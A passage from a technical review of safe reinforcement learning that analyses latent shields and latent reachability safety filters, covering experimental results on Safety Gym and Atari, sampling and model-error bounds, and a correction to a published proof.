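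The best score can be an unstable measure. On Seaquest, the shield lowered it by 38% with DreamerV2 but raised it thirtyfold with DreamerV3, from 4,860 to 145,550. The change of agent and safety rule may explain some of this reversal, but so may one very long game. On DoubleDunk, every agent that learned the game reached 24, so the best score doesn't distinguish between them. On Enduro, the five best scores differ by less than 1%.

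Goodall and Belardinelli suggest, reasonably, that the scores were higher because a player who avoids being hit in these games survives longer and collects more points. That makes Atari a favourable test for shielding, since the agent does not have to give up reward to be safe.

### Safety Gym, where safety costs reward

In Safety Gym, by contrast, avoiding hazards often means taking a longer route to the goal. Goodall and Belardinelli tested AMBS there in 2024 on three navigation tasks. Each time the robot reaches a goal, a new goal appears elsewhere. PointGoal1 uses a simple robot that turns and moves forwards or backwards. CarGoal1 uses a robot with two independently driven wheels, which is harder to steer. Both robots must avoid blue hazard areas. PointGoal2 has a larger arena with more hazards, plus vases that the robot must not hit.

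The agents received only 64 × 64 colour images from the robot's point of view. A hazard behind the robot is out of sight, so the shield can predict a collision with it only if the latent state still encodes the hazard's position.

Goodall and Belardinelli combined AMBS with each of their three ways of putting cost into the task policy's training, PENL, PLPG and COPT. The baseline was again DreamerV3 with an augmented Lagrangian. Every result is an average over five seeds with a 95% confidence interval:

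| Task | Measure | AMBS + PENL | AMBS + PLPG | AMBS + COPT | Lagrangian |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PointGoal1, 1M frames | Violations | 9,354 ± 3,734 | 13,937 ± 1,722 | 10,766 ± 2,877 | 24,996 ± 6,627 |
| | Return | 17.32 ± 3.29 | 17.76 ± 2.18 | 18.19 ± 1.72 | 19.15 ± 0.92 |
| PointGoal2, 1.5M frames | Violations | 29,720 ± 3,850 | 30,673 ± 1,800 | 30,839 ± 4,647 | 52,157 ± 6,151 |
| | Return | 10.64 ± 2.61 | 10.30 ± 3.44 | 9.16 ± 4.07 | 15.78 ± 1.84 |
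| CarGoal1, 1M frames | Violations | 11,423 ± 1,479 | 13,236 ± 3,294 | 14,500 ± 4,675 | 28,639 ± 4,644 |
| | Return | 8.87 ± 2.95 | 5.86 ± 2.30 | 5.96 ± 4.15 | 11.23 ± 4.10 |

These results are the strongest evidence in the four studies that agents with a latent shield commit fewer violations. Violations fell by 41% to 63%, and on every task the interval for each shielded agent lies entirely below the baseline's. The shielded agents still spent a lot of time in hazards. On PointGoal1, the safest of them averaged about nine violations per 1,000 frames, which is the usual length of an episode.

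The shielded agents also had lower returns on every task. Returns were 5% to 10% lower on PointGoal1, where the intervals overlap, and 33% to 42% lower on PointGoal2, where they do not. Goodall and Belardinelli point out that the PointGoal2 agents were still improving when training ended, so part of the difference may reflect slower learning rather than a permanently lower return.

### The ten-million-frame run

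Goodall and Belardinelli trained all four agents for 10 million frames on PointGoal1 to see whether the slower ones would catch up. PLPG reached a return of 19.45, close to the Lagrangian agent's 19.74, and COPT reached 18.66. The simple penalty, PENL, ended at 16.60, slightly below its result after one million frames. Goodall and Belardinelli say PENL appears to diverge, and this was their main argument for the more complicated methods. The final returns support this only weakly, because the 95% intervals for all four agents overlap.

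By the end of the long run, the Lagrangian agent had committed 46,153 violations on average, while the averages for the three shielded agents lay between 17,049 and 19,039. The totals also show when the violations happened, if the long runs began like the short ones:

| Violations per 1,000 frames | Average of the shielded agents | Lagrangian |
|---|---|---|
| First million frames | 11.4 | 25.0 |
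| Remaining nine million | 0.75 | 2.4 |

Both kinds of agent committed more than half of their violations in the first tenth of training. Training reduced the violation rate by a factor of 10 or more, whereas the rates of the shielded agents and the baseline differed by a factor of two to three. The unshielded Lagrangian agent was far safer after its first million frames than the shielded agents were during theirs. A shield is most useful when the policy is untrained, but at that stage a latent shield's model and backup policy are untrained too.

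The Lagrangian agent's later violation rate is also consistent with its cost limit, which allows about three violations per 1,000 steps. If each frame is one step, the agent committed 2.4 per 1,000, and training did not reward it for going lower. The shielded agents' penalties have no such allowance, so training keeps pushing their cost towards zero. A Lagrangian agent with a limit of 0.3 instead of 1 might have matched the shielded agents late in training, but Goodall and Belardinelli report only one limit.

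### Separating the shield from the rest of the agent

In most of these comparisons, the shielded agent differs from its baseline in more than the shield. The 2021 agent also has a violation loss and receives punishments for unsafe and overridden actions. The 2024 agents' task policy is trained with a strong cost penalty. For the Safety Gym results, a useful control would be an agent with the same penalty and no shield. Its violations on PointGoal1 would show whether the reduction came mostly from the penalty (if there were 10,000) or from the shield (if there were 20,000). AMBS had unstable returns without penalties, which suggests that the shield works better with the penalty but doesn't show how well the penalty would work alone.

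The DreamerV3 experiments on Atari come closest to isolating the shield's effect. The task policy trains on reward alone, as in plain DreamerV3, so the large reductions in violations on KungFuMaster and DoubleDunk are good evidence that overriding actions can prevent them. Some of the effect may still be indirect, because the backup policy changes what the agent experiences and the cost predictor changes what the world model learns to represent.

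There is even less evidence for the individual parts of AMBS. None of the four studies compared AMBS with the 2021 shield on the same task, or compared AMBS with and without its safety critics. The critics should help with distant hazards, as in the conveyor-belt example, but no measurement shows that they do in an Atari game or for a robot. In 2024, Goodall and Belardinelli listed a closer investigation of the method's key components as future work.

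The published results include only returns or scores and violation counts, which aren't enough to determine why a shield failed. If a violation follows an action the shield accepted, the look-ahead test missed the danger, and the shield needs a better world model or more cautious thresholds. If it follows an action the shield rejected, the backup policy could not avoid the violation, perhaps because the test reacted too late, and the shield needs a better backup policy or a longer horizon. The shield already accepts or rejects an action at every step, so a log of those decisions would be enough to distinguish these two cases.

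## The probability bound that sampled rollouts give

Besides counting violations in particular training runs, Goodall and Belardinelli prove bounds on how far a shield's estimate can be from the real probability of staying safe. The estimate can be wrong because the shield samples a limited number of rollouts and because the world model differs from the real environment.

Starting from state $s$, the task policy stays safe for $n$ steps with probability $\mu$ in the real environment and $\hat\mu$ in the world model. The shield computes $\tilde\mu$, the share of its $m$ rollouts that are safe, without access to either probability.

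### Sampling error with exact dynamics

Suppose that the shield could sample rollouts from the real environment. Goodall and Belardinelli assign each rollout the value 1 if it is safe and 0 if it is not, so $\tilde\mu$ is the average of $m$ independent values with expected value $\mu$. Hoeffding's inequality limits how often such an average strays from its expected value:

$$\Pr\big(|\tilde\mu-\mu|\ge\varepsilon\big)\le 2e^{-2m\varepsilon^2}$$

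Setting the right-hand side to $\delta$ and solving for $m$ gives the number of rollouts that keeps the error below $\varepsilon$ with probability at least $1-\delta$:

$$m \ge \frac{1}{2\varepsilon^2}\ln\frac{2}{\delta}$$

For $\varepsilon = 0.09$ and $\delta = 0.01$, the formula gives 328 rollouts. This number does not depend on the size of the state space, so it is the same for a small grid and a complicated game. Halving $\varepsilon$ quadruples the number, while lowering $\delta$ from 1% to 0.01% less than doubles it.

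The acceptance rule uses this result by requiring the share of safe rollouts to be at least $1-\Delta+\varepsilon$. If this estimate is off by at most $\varepsilon$, the real probability of staying safe is at least $1-\Delta$.

### Adding the error of a learned model

A latent shield samples from the world model, so more rollouts bring $\tilde\mu$ closer to $\hat\mu$, which may differ from $\mu$. To bound that difference, Goodall and Belardinelli assume that the model is nearly right about each step. They measure the error with total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. If a real coin lands heads 50% of the time and the model predicts 51%, the distance is 0.01.

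Let $\alpha$ be the largest such distance between the real and the predicted distribution of the next state, over all states. A technique called coupling, which runs both systems side by side on shared randomness, shows how this error grows with the number of steps:

1. Start the real system and the model in the same state $s$.
2. While they agree, draw their next states together so that they differ as rarely as possible. For the two coins, draw one random number between 0 and 1. The real coin lands heads if the number is below 0.50 and the model's coin if it is below 0.51, so they differ 1% of the time. For any two distributions, the smallest achievable chance of a difference equals their total variation distance, which here is at most $\alpha$.
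3. After the first difference, let the two systems run independently.
4. The chance that they differ at some point within $n$ steps is at most $n\alpha$. If they never differ, their traces are identical, and either both are safe or both are unsafe.

It follows that

$$|\mu-\hat\mu|\le n\alpha$$

The real risk can come close to this bound. If the environment has a 0.15% chance of a violation at every step and the model predicts none, the real risk over 30 steps is 4.4%, and the bound is 4.5%.

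The proof also shows that the model needs to be accurate only in states that the task policy can reach from $s$ within $n$ steps, because the two systems agree until their first difference. Goodall and Belardinelli similarly suggest that accuracy in the safety-relevant part of the state space may be enough.

To keep the total error below $\varepsilon$, allow half of it for the model and half for sampling. The model's half requires $\alpha \le \varepsilon/(2n)$. Replacing $\varepsilon$ by $\varepsilon/2$ in Hoeffding's bound gives the sampling requirement:

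$$m\ge\frac{2}{\varepsilon^2}\ln\frac{2}{\delta}$$

This is four times as many rollouts as before, or 1,309 for $\varepsilon = 0.09$ and $\delta = 0.01$.

### A missing factor of two

In 2023, Goodall and Belardinelli stated the model condition as $\alpha\le\varepsilon/n$, which permits twice as much error. The difference comes from a mistake in their appendix. Total variation distance is half the sum of the absolute differences between two distributions. Their lemma correctly shows that the distance after $t$ steps is at most $\alpha t$, so the sum is at most $2\alpha t$. The main proof uses $\alpha n$ for the sum instead of $2\alpha n$.

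A small example shows that the weaker condition isn't enough. Suppose the model predicts a 5% chance of a violation at the first step and none afterwards, while the real chance is 5.3% at the first step and 0.3% at each of the next 29. Each prediction is off by 0.003, which equals $\varepsilon/n$ for $\varepsilon=0.09$ and $n=30$. The probability of staying safe is 0.95 in the model and about 0.868 in reality. With 1,309 rollouts, the estimate misses the real value by more than 0.09 about 10% of the time, although the theorem's bound is 1%.

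Under the 2023 condition, model error alone can reach the full error allowance, and sampling error can add half that amount. The shield could then accept an action with a 14.5% risk when its nominal tolerance is 10%. The 2024 version of the theorem has the correct constant.

Both published proofs also take a questionable step when they bound the difference between $\mu$ and $\hat\mu$ by comparing the average time the two systems spend in each state. That average does not determine the chance of staying safe throughout. For example, a robot that tosses a coin once and then spends all 30 steps either inside or outside a hazard is in the hazard half the time on average, and so is a robot that tosses again at every step. But the first robot stays safe throughout in half of its attempts, and the second in about one in a billion. The coupling argument confirms the 2024 conclusion without this step,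 so the flaw affects only the proof.

### The condition in terms of KL divergence

For continuous environments, Goodall and Belardinelli state the model condition in terms of the KL divergence from the real distribution to the predicted one. Pinsker's inequality connects the two measures of error:

$$D_{\mathrm{TV}}\le\sqrt{\tfrac12 D_{\mathrm{KL}}}$$

If the KL divergence at every step is at most $\varepsilon^2/(2n^2)$, the total variation distance is at most $\varepsilon/(2n)$, as the coupling argument requires. For $\varepsilon=0.09$ and $n=30$, the limit on the KL divergence is $4.5\times10^{-6}$ nats (one nat is about 1.44 bits).

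A robot moving along a line shows how small this is. Suppose its next position is normally distributed with a standard deviation $\sigma$ of 1 cm, and the model predicts the right standard deviation but a mean that is off by $d$. The KL divergence is then $d^2/(2\sigma^2)$, so $d$ can be at most 0.03 mm.

The limit is stricter than it needs to be. The KL divergence between whole traces is the sum of the expected divergences at each step, so it is at most $n$ times the largest of them. Applying Pinsker's inequality once to the whole trace, instead of to each step, gives

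$$|\mu-\hat\mu|\le\sqrt{\tfrac{n}{2}\max_s D_{\mathrm{KL}}}$$

The per-step limit becomes $\varepsilon^2/(2n)$, which is 30 times larger for $n=30$, and the robot's mean can be off by up to 0.16 mm. Neither paper uses this version, which can also replace the maximum divergence with the average along real traces, so a brief lapse in accuracy does not necessarily break the guarantee.

Earlier theory gives the amount of data an agent needs for the KL condition to hold with high probability in some kinds of environment. Goodall and Belardinelli list Gaussian dynamics, linear systems and several classes of nonlinear systems from robotics. There is no comparable result for DreamerV3's neural network in an Atari game, and the condition is hard to check by experiment. Detecting an error of 0.0015 in a next-state distribution would take very many samples from the same state, and an agent that sees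 camera images may never visit exactly the same state twice.

### The published settings

The following values are for $\varepsilon=0.09$, $\delta=0.01$ and $n=30$:

| Requirement | Value |
|---|---|
| Rollouts, exact dynamics | at least 328 |
| Rollouts, learned model | at least 1,309 |
| Total variation error per step | at most 0.0015 |
| KL error per step, as published | at most $4.5\times10^{-6}$ nats |
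| KL error per step, from whole traces | at most $1.35\times10^{-4}$ nats |

The Safety Gym experiments used 512 rollouts, and Goodall and Belardinelli list $\delta=0.01$ among their settings. That is enough rollouts for exact dynamics but not for a learned model. With $m=512$, the learned-model bound guarantees only

$$\delta = 2e^{-m\varepsilon^2/2}=2e^{-2.07}\approx 0.25$$

This figure includes errors in both directions, but the shield accepts a dangerous action only if it overestimates safety. Counting only overestimates halves the figure to about 0.13.

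The shortfall matters less than it appears to, because Hoeffding's inequality gives a loose bound when the risk is small. The shield accepts an action only if at most 5 of the 512 rollouts are unsafe. An action with a 2.5% risk in the model passes this test about 1% of the time by the exact binomial formula, and riskier actions pass less often. So the test rules out model risks above 2.5% with 99% confidence. The tolerance is 10%, which leaves 7.5 percentage points for model error, or 0.25 points per step over 30 steps. By this calculation, 512 rollouts are enough for $\delta=0.01$, and the model can be slightly less accurate than the published theorem requires.

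The guarantee's main weakness is therefore the accuracy of the model. Extra rollouts only estimate the model's predicted probability more precisely. A million rollouts would give that probability to three decimal places, but they wouldn't correct an error in the model.

### DreamerV3's training loss does not settle the matter

DreamerV3 already appears to be trained towards meeting the KL condition, since its loss includes the KL divergence between posterior and prior. Goodall and Belardinelli cite this loss to justify using DreamerV3 in a shield.

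However, Hafner and colleagues deliberately limit how far training pushes this divergence down. The term that trains the predictor is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{dyn}}=\max\big(1,\ D_{\mathrm{KL}}(q(z_t\mid h_t,o_t)\,\|\,p(z_t\mid h_t))\big)$$

Once the divergence at a step falls below 1 nat, the divergence term in the training loss is constant and has no effect on training. This technique, called free bits, lets training concentrate on reconstructing observations and predicting rewards. One nat is about 220,000 times the published limit and about 7,400 times the looser limit from whole traces. By Pinsker's inequality, a divergence of 1 nat allows a total variation error of up to 0.71 per step. After two steps, the bound on the estimate's error is above 1, which is uninformative because two probabilities can't differ by more than 1.

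A loss near 1 nat does not mean that the model is bad, though. The loss compares the prediction with what the encoder reports after it has seen the outcome, so it also includes randomness that no model could predict. Suppose a fair coin appears on the screen and the model predicts 50% heads. The prediction is perfect. But the encoder sees which side came up, so the divergence is $\ln 2\approx0.69$ nats every time. In general, the average loss has two components:

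$$\mathbb{E}_{o}\big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}(q(z\mid h,o)\,\|\,p(z\mid h))\big] = D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\bar q(z\mid h)\,\|\,p(z\mid h)) + I(z;o\mid h)$$

Here $\bar q$ is the encoder's distribution averaged over all the observations that might come next. The first term on the right is the model's error. The second is the information that the new observation gives about the latent state, and it can be large even if the model is perfect. For example, the Atari emulator repeats the previous action with 25% probability. When repeating it has a visible effect, a perfect model has an average loss of about 0.56 nats from this source alone.

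Some of the model's error may also be irrelevant to safety. A model that mispredicts the flicker of a background star has a positive divergence, but it can still estimate the collision risk exactly.

A loss below 1 nat does not show that the model is accurate either. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a missile hits the player, everything else is predictable, and the encoder always recognises a hit. Let $p$ be the model's predicted chance of a hit. When a hit occurs, the divergence is $-\ln p$, and training raises $p$ until it reaches about 37%, where the divergence is 1 nat. When no hit occurs, the divergence is $-\ln(1-p)$, which is then about 0.46 nats. That is below the threshold, so training doesn't lower $p$ again. The model can therefore settle on a predicted chance of 37% when the real chance is 10%.

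This calculation, which follows from the published formula and not from an experiment, shows that the loss can look fully minimised while the prediction is wrong by far more than the theorem allows. In this example the error would make the shield too cautious rather than too permissive. In a real game, other unpredictable details usually add to the divergence and lift it above the threshold, so training continues to correct the prediction.

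### How much experience a table would need

In a small environment, an agent can do without a neural network and count what happens. If it has taken action $a$ in state $s$ a thousand times and ended up in $s'$ on 200 of those occasions, it estimates the transition probability as 0.2. Goodall and Belardinelli prove that such a table is within $\alpha$ of the real dynamics in a given state, with probability at least $1-\delta$, if the agent has tried each action that the policy is at all likely to take at least

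$$\frac{|S|^2}{\alpha^2}\ln\frac{2|A||S|}{\delta}$$

times in that state. $|S|$ is the number of states and $|A|$ the number of actions.

For a grid with 100 squares, four actions, $\alpha=0.0015$ and $\delta=0.01$, this is about 50 billion trials of each action in each square. Goodall and Belardinelli note that in a grid world the agent can move to only about four squares from any given one, so 4 can replace $|S|$, which reduces the requirement to about 57 million trials. Their proof shows that half that number is enough, and a sharper standard inequality for estimated distributions reduces it to about 1.6 million. Across all 400 combinations of square and action, that is still 640 million trials, while an entire Atari run in their experiments had 10 million decisions.

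These numbers are sufficient but not necessary. An agent that knew its grid was deterministic would need far fewer trials. The formula is mainly useful for showing how much more data a smaller $\alpha$ requires, since the requirement grows with $1/\alpha^2$. For a fixed $\varepsilon$, doubling the horizon halves the permitted $\alpha$ and so requires four times as much data. Goodall and Belardinelli left an experimental check of the tabular results to future work.

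### When the agent cannot see the state

The results so far assume that the agent sees the full state. In an Atari game or a Safety Gym task it sees only images, and its latent state $b$ has to summarise everything it has observed and done. Goodall and Belardinelli extend the argument with the following inequality:

$$D\big(\mathcal{T}(s'\mid b),\widehat{\mathcal{T}}(s'\mid b)\big)\le D\big(\mathcal{T}(b'\mid b),\widehat{\mathcal{T}}(b'\mid b)\big)$$

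$\mathcal{T}$ stands for the real transition probabilities under the policy and $\widehat{\mathcal{T}}$ for the model's, and $D$ can be total variation distance, KL divergence or a similar measure. The inequality means that the model's implied prediction of the next real state is at least as accurate as its prediction of the next latent state. It is an instance of the data-processing inequality, which says that passing two distributions through the same process can't make them easier to tell apart. Here the process is the step from a latent state to the real states it might represent.

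The theorem assumes that the latent state is a sufficient summary, which means that knowing the entire history would not improve the agent's knowledge of the current state:

$$p(s_t\mid o_{\le t},a_{\le t})=p(s_t\mid b_t)$$

Without this assumption, accurate latent predictions guarantee very little. If the latent state no longer encodes the position of a hazard behind a Safety Gym robot, the model may predict the next latent states accurately and still estimate the risk of reversing incorrectly.

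The proof also requires a latent state to have the same meaning in imagination as in reality, because the data-processing inequality applies only if the same process converts latent states to real states in both systems. If the model imagines a latent vector that the encoder has never produced from a real image, no real situation defines what that vector means, and the violation head's output for it is a guess.

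Goodall and Belardinelli hope that the theorems for visible states will apply because DreamerV3 minimises an upper bound on the relevant divergence. They do not claim to have shown that any trained model meets the condition.

### Parts of the shield that the theorem leaves out

The sampling argument assumes a reliable test of whether a rollout is safe. Goodall and Belardinelli justify this assumption by noting that the shield has access to the states in the fully observable case. A latent shield uses its cost predictor instead, and the theorem does not account for that predictor's mistakes. If the predictor misclassifies 3% of rollouts, the estimate can be off by another 3 percentage points, and sampling more rollouts will not reduce this error.

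The theorem also assumes that rollouts cover all $n$ steps. In the experiments, rollouts last 15 steps, and the safety critics cover later steps less strictly, because the test can pass a final state with a 50% risk of a later violation. The strict guarantee therefore covers at most the 15 imagined steps. For $n=15$, the published KL limit rises to $1.8\times10^{-5}$ nats.

The theorem compares next-state distributions averaged over the actions that the policy might choose, but the shield tests one proposed action. Suppose the policy chooses a certain action once in 1,000 steps and the model is completely wrong about its effects. This adds at most 0.001 to the average error, so the error at that state can still be within the limit of 0.0015. But when the policy proposes that action, all 512 rollouts begin with a false prediction. To cover this case, the model must predict the first step accurately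 for the action being tested, and the agent has the least data about actions it rarely takes.

Finally, $\mu$ describes the task policy acting alone, whereas the shielded agent may switch to the backup policy at any step. After a false alarm, a poorly trained backup policy may crash the agent on a path that the task policy would have followed safely. The bound does not include the backup policy, so it does not limit how often the shielded agent commits violations, even if the world model is perfect.

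### Rare violations need many rollouts

Sampling also has a limit of its own when the tolerated risk is small. If all $m$ rollouts are clean, a true risk $p$ would have produced this result with probability $(1-p)^m$. Setting this to 5% gives the largest risk that is still plausible at 95% confidence:

$$p = 1-0.05^{1/m}\approx\frac{3}{m}$$

For $m=512$, the bound is about 0.6%. An action with a 0.5% risk of a violation produces 512 rollouts without one about 8% of the time, and an action with a 0.1% risk does so about 60% of the time. Such risks may be acceptable in a video game, but a physical machine that took them several times a second would soon have an accident.

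Hoeffding's bound is especially inefficient here. With a tolerance of 0.05%, $\varepsilon$ can't be larger than 0.0005, and the formula for exact dynamics requires 10.6 million rollouts at $\delta=0.01$. A rule that accepts an action only if none of its sampled rollouts is unsafe needs about 9,200, because the number grows with $1/p$ instead of $1/\varepsilon^2$, but it also rejects many actions that meet the tolerance. Under either rule, the model must be extremely accurate. Over 30 steps, a total model error of 0.0005 allows a total variation error of only $1.7\times10^{-5}$ per step.

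DreamerV3's own randomness may hide small risks as well. Hafner and colleagues mix 1% of a uniform distribution into every latent variable, so no prediction is ever completely certain. With 32 such variables, a 15-step rollout contains 480 draws, of which about five come from the uniform part. The network can learn to tolerate this noise by storing important facts in several variables. If it hasn't, some rollouts may contain violations caused by the noise rather than the environment.

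For their 2026 shield based on Gaussian processes, Goodall and Belardinelli calculated how many samples a safety level of 0.9999 per step would require at $\delta=0.01$, and found that they could not check that many in a reasonable time. The clean-sample formula gives about 46,000. They tried at most 5,000, which supports a level of about 0.999. The computation needed for checking grows with the number of samples times the length of each rollout, which they describe as an inherent limitation of sampling-based approaches.

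### From one decision to a whole episode

The failure probability $\delta$ applies to each decision separately. With $\delta=0.01$, an episode of 1,000 decisions may contain about ten in which the estimate is off by more than $\varepsilon$. Such an error does not always lead to a violation, because the estimate may overestimate the risk or the action may be safe anyway.

A moderate increase in rollouts solves this problem. Setting $\delta=10^{-5}$ for each decision keeps the chance of any miss in 1,000 decisions below 1%, and raises the requirement from 1,309 rollouts to 3,014. Adding rollouts doesn't reduce model errors in the same way, because they recur from one decision to the next.

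The tolerance $\Delta$ is harder to extend to a whole episode. If each 30-step window carries a 10% risk of a violation, the probability of completing 100 windows without one is $0.9^{100}\approx0.00003$, so a violation within 3,000 steps is almost certain. Repeating the test at every step does not prevent this, because a steady risk of 0.35% per step amounts to 10% over 30 steps and looks equally acceptable at every check.

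The published settings require at least 99% of sampled rollouts to be safe, but this helps only partly. Even if the model is exact, a real risk of 1% per window gives a 63% chance of at least one violation in 100 windows. The Gaussian-process shield's safety level of 0.999 gives the same chance over 1,000 steps.

To keep the total risk over 100 windows below 5%, the risk in each window must be below about 0.05%, which raises the problem of rare events again.

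Instead of applying a fixed tolerance to each window, a shield can track how much risk remains. In *Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025), the agent carries a "safety level" from state to state. At each step it chooses its action probabilities together with safety levels for the possible next states, and the shield allows only combinations that fit the current level. For example, if the level is 5% and two next states are equally likely, the agent could continue with a level of 10% in one and 0% in the other, because the average is still 5%. The lowest level it may assign to a state depends on the least risk that any policy could achieve from there. This gives a guarantee for the whole run from the initial state, but the shield needs to know the transition probabilities. A latent shield could track risk in a similar way with estimated probabilities, but its errors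 would accumulate along with the risk.

Heck, Macák and colleagues (2026) prove in *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* that shields for probabilistic safety, even if they track risk, can't keep both of the strong guarantees that classical shields offer: safety and maximal permissiveness (blocking no more than necessary). For example, a robot may be allowed a total risk of 5% on a route with two optional shortcuts that each carry a 4% risk. Either shortcut is acceptable alone, but taking both brings the risk to 7.8%, so a shield that always permits both is unsafe. Always forbidding both is too strict, and permitting the first and then forbidding the second may block the more useful one. Heck and colleagues therefore offer several constructions, some with weaker guarantees and some that keep the strong safety guarantee but give up permissiveness.

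## Learned safety values in place of sampled rollouts

The shields described so far estimate how likely the task policy is to cause a violation in the near future. Since 2025, robotics researchers have developed latent safety filters, which estimate whether any policy could still avoid failure. *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis* (Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy, 2025) introduced the design. It is based on Hamilton–Jacobi (HJ) reachability, a branch of control theory that computes the states from which a system will fail whatever it does. Classical HJ reachability requires equations of motion and a mathematical description of failure, and both are very hard to write for a robot arm that must not spill a bag of sweets. Nakamura and colleagues run the analysis inside a world model instead.

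### The safety value

A margin function $\ell(z)$ gives each latent state $z$ a number that is negative if the state is a failure and positive otherwise. In a hand-built model it is often the distance to the nearest obstacle. No such distance exists for a spill, so Nakamura and colleagues train a classifier on images labelled safe ($z^+$) or failed ($z^-$), with the loss

$$\mathcal{L} = \frac{1}{N_{\text{safe}}}\sum_{z^+}\max\big(0,\ \delta-\ell(z^+)\big) + \frac{1}{N_{\text{fail}}}\sum_{z^-}\max\big(0,\ \delta+\ell(z^-)\big)$$

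Here $\delta$ is a small positive constant. The loss reaches zero once every safe state scores at least $\delta$ and every failed state scores at most $-\delta$. The loss averages over each class separately, so rare failures have as much total weight as safe states. The violation heads in latent shields are not balanced this way.

The safety value then satisfies

$$V(z) = \min\Big\{\ell(z),\ \max_a V(z')\Big\}$$

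where $z'$ is the state that the world model predicts after action $a$. $V(z)$ is the smallest margin the agent will ever reach if it acts as safely as possible from now on. If it is negative, failure is unavoidable. A latent shield's safety critic adds up expected costs, whereas this value depends only on the worst moment.

The conveyor belt, shortened to a single square, gives a three-state example. A robot beside the belt can stay there or step on. On the belt, every action leads into the acid, and a robot in the acid stays there. The calculation starts with each value equal to the margin and applies the equation repeatedly:

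| | Beside the belt | On the belt | In the acid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Margin | 1 | 1 | −1 |
| First update | min{1, max(1, 1)} = 1 | min{1, −1} = −1 | −1 |
| Second update | min{1, max(1, −1)} = 1 | −1 | −1 |

After that, nothing changes. The belt has a positive margin, because nothing has gone wrong yet, but a negative value, because the acid is now unavoidable. The state beside the belt keeps its value of 1 because the robot can stay there.

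The result depends on the starting values. If the value beside the belt were 0, the equation would also hold, since min{1, max(0, −1)} = 0, and the same is true of any number from −1 to 1. A network that adjusts its estimates until both sides agree could settle on any of these. In mathematical terms, the update is not a contraction, as *A Unified Bellman Operator for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes: repeating it doesn't necessarily bring different estimates closer together. Jaime Fisac and colleagues solved this problem in 2019 by adding a discount factor:

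$$V(z) = (1-\gamma)\,\ell(z) + \gamma\min\Big\{\ell(z),\ \max_a V(z')\Big\}$$

The equation for the state beside the belt now has only one solution, which is 1. *λ-Reachability* (2026) interprets $\gamma$ as the probability that the episode continues. The solution approaches the original value as $\gamma$ approaches 1.

Discounting makes the value too high when failure is far away. With the margins above, a state that will inevitably reach the acid in $k$ steps has the value $1-2\gamma^k$. For $\gamma = 0.9$, this is −0.8 one step away but positive from seven steps away, so a robot at the start of a long belt would count as safe. *Reachability-Preserving Bellman Operator for the Discounted Reach-Cost Value Function* (2026) argues more generally that some discounted formulations change the meaning of the original value. Nakamura and colleagues used $\gamma = 0.9999$, for which the value becomes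 positive only at about 6,900 steps.

### Training on imagined rollouts

There are far too many latent states to list their values in a table, so two networks approximate the solution. The critic $Q(z,a)$ estimates the safety value of taking action $a$ in state $z$, and the actor $\pi_{\text{safe}}(z)$ learns the safest action. They train inside a finished world model, without further contact with the environment:

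1. **Start.** Encode a random image from the recorded data. An arbitrary latent vector might not correspond to any real situation.
2. **Roll out.** Let the actor choose actions in the world model for a limited number of steps (25 in the simplest task), so that the predictions do not drift too far from the data.
3. **Update the critic.** For each imagined transition from $z$ to $z'$, move $Q(z,a)$ towards the target
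$$y = (1-\gamma)\,\ell(z) + \gamma\min\big\{\ell(z),\ Q(z',\pi_{\text{safe}}(z'))\big\}$$
4. **Update the actor.** Adjust $\pi_{\text{safe}}$ towards actions with a higher $Q$.

The target includes the critic's own estimate for the next state, so over many updates the effect of a failure spreads to states more than 25 steps earlier. With only a few possible actions, the program can compare their $Q$ values directly and does not need an actor.

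### The runtime rule

When the task policy proposes an action, the filter predicts the next latent state $\hat z'$ and applies a threshold $\epsilon$:

$$a_{\text{exec}} = \begin{cases}\pi_{\text{task}}(z) & \text{if } V(\hat z') > \epsilon\\ \pi_{\text{safe}}(z) & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

Suppose the undiscounted value is exact, the environment is deterministic and $\epsilon = 0$. The filter accepts an action only if the next state has a positive value. By the value equation, the safety policy can then choose an action that leads to a state with at least as high a value, so the agent can avoid failure indefinitely. The set of states with non-negative value corresponds to the winning region of a classical shield, which a later section covers.

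An exact filter also makes almost no needless overrides, because a negative value means that the rejected action would have made failure unavoidable. A latent shield that tests the task policy makes more of them, as in the earlier example of the car approaching a red light. An exact filter would let the car drive on and intervene only when the proposed action would make it impossible to stop in time. RECREG comes close to this behavior if its backup policy is good enough.

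The argument fails if the value is only approximate. A single state with a wrongly positive value can let the agent into a region where no action can keep it safe. Jang and Xiao (2026), in *Reliable Conditioned Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability via Subsolution Learning on Exact Local Windows*, point out that errors in learned reachability values can have either sign, so a network can rate unsafe states as safe without any warning. A positive threshold allows for small errors but causes some needless overrides.

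Nakamura and colleagues state that their implementation has no formal assurance, because the world model, the classifier and the value function can all be wrong. Even a perfect solution would guarantee safety only within the model's representation of the world. In *When World Models Lie*, Cao and Bansal (2026) simulated a robot arm that must not knock over a vase, and a filter of this kind took control only after the vase had tilted too far to save.

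### A simulated car, toppling blocks and a bag of Skittles

Nakamura and colleagues first tested the filter on a simulated car that moves at constant speed and steers around a circular obstacle. The problem has only three state variables, so they could compute the exact safety value on a grid and check the filter against it. They trained the world model on 2,000 trajectories of random driving, recorded as images and headings. The latent filter classified 97.6% of states correctly. It rated 0.3% of all states safe when they were unsafe, and 2.1% unsafe when they were safe. A network with access to the true state and dynamics classified 98.1% correctly, but rated more unsafe states as safe (1.1% of all states).

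The safety policy was less reliable than these figures suggest. Of 250 starting states from which the exact controller could avoid the obstacle, the safety policy avoided it from 240. In a separate test, the world model's training data contained no right turns. This made the filter too cautious in this case, as it rated states unsafe when the only escape was to turn right.

In the second task, a simulated arm had to lift a green block from between two red ones. It was allowed to touch and tilt the red blocks but not knock them over. In one unsafe sequence, the safety value became negative at step 14, when the red blocks began to tip, while the classifier detected failure only at step 28, when they had fallen.

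The task policy was a DreamerV3 agent trained with a penalty for knocking blocks over. One baseline, SQRL, used the same world model and classifier, but its critic estimated the discounted risk of a violation under a separate safety policy. That critic has the same recursive form as the AMBS safety critic with a violation cost of 1. Each method had 50 trials:

| Method | Lifted safely | Knocked a block over | Did not finish |
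|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 64% | 36% | 0% |
| SQRL, risk threshold 0.1 | 68% | 28% | 4% |
| SQRL, risk threshold 0.05 | 8% | 22% | 70% |
| Latent safety filter | 80% | 20% | 0% |

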